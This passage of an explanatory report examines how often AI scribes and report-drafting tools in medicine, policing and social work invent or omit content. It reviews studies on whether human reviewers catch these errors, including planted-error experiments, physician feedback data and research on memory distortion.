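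Reducing omissions can introduce more unsupported content. Hossain and colleagues built a system that lists the medical concepts in a transcript, finds those missing from a draft note and prompts a model to add them. The revised notes included more of what the therapists had written in every setting they tried. But an AI judge found support in the transcript for only 75% of the 4,703 added claims. The researchers can't tell how many of the rest were invented and how many had support that the judge missed in a long transcript.

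### Social work records

Social workers in Britain also use these tools. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of English local authorities piloting software that records care assessments and summarises them in standard templates. According to research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited by CARE, 85 authorities use AI transcription in social care.

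The Institute's study, published in February 2026, is the main source of first-hand evidence. It drew on 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Many welcomed the tools and reported saving time, but some also described false content in official records, including warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts when the person had mentioned none.

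A template with a section on risk may prompt such an entry, as "Physical examination" does, though this is a guess. The study collected people's experiences and did not measure how often the tools invent something, so there is no figure for social work to compare with the census of clinical notes.

The damage may also be harder to undo. A doctor can repeat an examination, but a social worker can't repeat a conversation to check what a parent said. The record may later reach a family court, and *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that the tools are already affecting the integrity of written documents there. The person who files the note remains responsible for it. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the professional association BASW, reports the Institute's warning that inaccurate notes could bring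 social workers "professional or legal repercussions".

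## Whether human reviewers catch invented content

Police departments and clinics rely on the person who signs the draft to remove invented content. EFF found that Draft One keeps no first draft, so nobody can count the corrections made to police reports. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in medicine, which used written drafts rather than recordings.

### What a reviewer has to notice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it independently. Psychologists studied it in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explains the bias as a problem of attention. People have limited attention, and they give less of it to a system they trust.

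Even an inattentive reader will probably notice a sentence about an officer turning into a frog, and can reject it without playing the recording. Plausible inventions are harder to catch because nothing in them looks wrong. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) gives the example of an AI-drafted witness statement that described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. To catch this, a reader has to remember that the interview contained no description, or go back and check. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had a similar problem with legal research tools, which cited real cases for principles the cases did not contain, and found the errors only by reading the cases.

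An omission leaves the reviewer no sentence to check. If the draft leaves out the man's request for a lawyer, the officer has to remember the request unprompted to notice that it is missing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify for this reason.

Reviewers' ability to catch invented content also depends on whether they were there. An officer who stood on the porch may remember that the man did not slam the door, and so can delete a claim that he did. But the same officer may approve "the man ran to the car" because it is true, without asking whether the recording shows it. A supervisor, a prosecutor or a patient's next doctor has only the file. Unless they play the recording, they can catch only contradictions and oddities, because a false sentence that fits the story looks the same as a true one.

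### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers measure a catch rate by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. In the experiment closest to everyday sign-off, Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and roughly the same share of the omissions.

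The physicians reviewed text drafts with no recording to check against, so the result applies to scribes and police reports only by analogy. They missed omissions about as often as other errors, so the result doesn't support the idea that people find omissions harder to catch. Fox and colleagues showed that AI judges do find them harder.

Reviewers do much better when their job is to find errors. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted.

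| Planted errors in the report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

These totals don't prove that the errors the radiologists logged were the planted ones, but they logged almost nothing in clean reports, so they probably found most of the planted errors. They also judged 71% of the invented findings to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant. In routine work, a doctor who notices an invented finding but considers it insignificant might leave it in.

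Fox and colleagues collected two other results from people looking for errors. In one, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 62%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact, because it leaves a gap in the sentence. In the other, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained an error, and were right 81% and 69% of the time.

The instruction to look for errors may explain part of the gap between these results and those of Biro and colleagues. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research by Luger and Sellen in which users often trusted fluent output unless someone explicitly told them to check facts. But the tasks and the errors also differed, and none of these studies compared the same reviewers with and without the instruction. Still, a clinic has reason to doubt that a doctor signing notes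 between patients will catch errors as well as a radiologist hired to find them.

Some also blame time pressure when reviewers accept AI errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

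*For the record* gives the most encouraging figure, reporting that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, which helps reviewers notice it. Language models smooth out such oddities, so their drafts may be harder to correct than raw transcription.

Without planted errors, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer missed something or there was nothing to find. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged too much.

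### Supervisors who were not there

The comparison of police reports that Adams took part in also tested reviewers who had only the file. In 354 evaluations, the 92 supervisors approved only about 22% of the reports, whether or not an officer had used Draft One, although they rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete. The lower rating makes sense because Draft One works from a transcript.

Adams and colleagues conclude that supervisors don't catch the information gap that such a tool leaves, but the ratings suggest that the supervisors noticed it to some extent and did not consider it a reason to reject the report. Either way, the report would have entered the record with the gap in it. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often supervisors catch invented content.

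### What clinicians report

Clinicians who use scribes every day do report errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted about individual notes. The data covered 50,123 consultations recorded with Abridge's scribe between June 2024 and October 2025. Only 467 of these consultations (0.93%) had a written comment. The researchers excluded 77 comments that were unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic.

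| Topic | Comments | Share | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | 18.5% | Wrong names, doses or instructions |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms or clinic phone numbers |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing surgical risks, diagnoses or examination findings |
| Misattribution | 37 | 9.5% | Statements credited to the wrong person |
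| Formatting | 34 | 8.7% | Text in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganised information |
| History, assessment and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, issues nobody had discussed |

The study doesn't give a separate share for invented content, which appears under several of these topics. In a survey of 279 physicians at the same hospital system, some said scribes had made up diagnoses, symptoms and examination findings.

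The shares partly reflect which physicians commented. Of the 470 physicians, 415 submitted no comments and one submitted 151. The sleep medicine group seems to come largely from a single specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine.

Nor can the comments show how many errors physicians catch. The number of reported errors is

*R* = *E* × *c* × *r*,

where *E* is the number of errors in the drafts, *c* the share that physicians catch and *r* the share of caught errors that they report. The study observed only *R*. Suppose that 10% of the drafts, about 5,000, contained one error each, and that each of the 390 comments reported one of them. Physicians might have caught 8% of the errors and reported them all, or caught every error and reported 8%. The first hospital would have thousands of false notes on file and the second none, but their comments would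 look the same. Dai and colleagues make the same point when they warn that physicians may fix an error without reporting it.

British doctors report checking more actively. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. 41% said they correct nearly all of it, and 16% said they correct a tenth or less. These answers have the same limitation, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed.

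### Highlights, citations and test errors

If people miss errors unaided, software could direct them to the doubtful passages. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three clinicians, all co-authors, who carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries. The sources were consultation transcripts and hospital records, with no audio. In a randomly chosen half of the reviews, software highlighted summary sentences that were probably unsupported, and source sentences that the summary had probably omitted.

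The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without highlights and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The study's headline figure of 79.0% is higher because it also counts every omission the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. Results varied much more between clinicians than with and without highlights. Without highlights, one clinician found 70% of the omissions and another found 20%.

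The highlights had no clear effect on whether clinicians corrected invented content. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences when they had highlights and 47% when they did not. But in the reviews with highlights, they edited the unsupported sentences that the software had flagged slightly less often than those it had missed (51% against 58%), so the flags can't explain the improvement. Clinicians left about half of the unsupported sentences unchanged in reviews that took 11 minutes on average, with the source open beside the summary. A GPT-5 model classified the sentences as unsupported, so some of them may have been acceptable.

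Reviewers may also have reason to distrust an automated judge's flags. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians often disagreed about whether such flags were genuine, with an agreement coefficient of only 0.24.

No published study appears to have tested whether evidence anchors help reviewers catch invented content. The closest evidence is about citations to medical literature. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the effect of the citations depended on whether the system was right.

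| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its sources. Still, the result fits the concern about the anchor at 1:22, where the reader hears a door slam and accepts that the man slammed it.

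Explanations of AI output don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

None of these experiments tested whether planted errors or forced edits help reviewers catch invented content. The odd details that some police systems insert can show whether an officer read the draft, but an officer who deletes an absurd sentence could still miss a plausible invented one. A rule that officers must write part of the report themselves, like the 10% minimum in Warren, makes them work on the text but doesn't make them check it against the recording.

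### Drafts that change what people remember

A reviewer who was present relies on memory, and reading a false draft may change that memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 432 people, who first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report of the incident that was either accurate or contained false information, and then took memory tests.

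The false information impaired participants' memory and changed how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers also tested two safeguards, having participants look for errors in the report and having them watch body-camera footage. They describe both as largely effective, though in a conference abstract Spearing and colleagues call the protection "partial".

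This supports the ACLU's worry about officers' memories only indirectly, because the participants had read about the incident, whereas an officer would have experienced it. First-hand memories might be more resistant to distortion, or stress might make them less so. An experiment with officers who draft reports of events they attended would test the worry more directly.

Footage may also protect people less than the study suggests. According to Discover Magazine's *even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, a falsified police report misled volunteers in another experiment even though the video did not support it. People who identified with the police were more susceptible, as in the study by Spearing and colleagues.

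The officer's memory matters most where the recording has a gap. If a draft says that the man slammed the door while the lens was covered, the officer can't check this against the footage. If reading that detail has already changed what the officer remembers, the officer may sign the draft in good faith even if it was invented.
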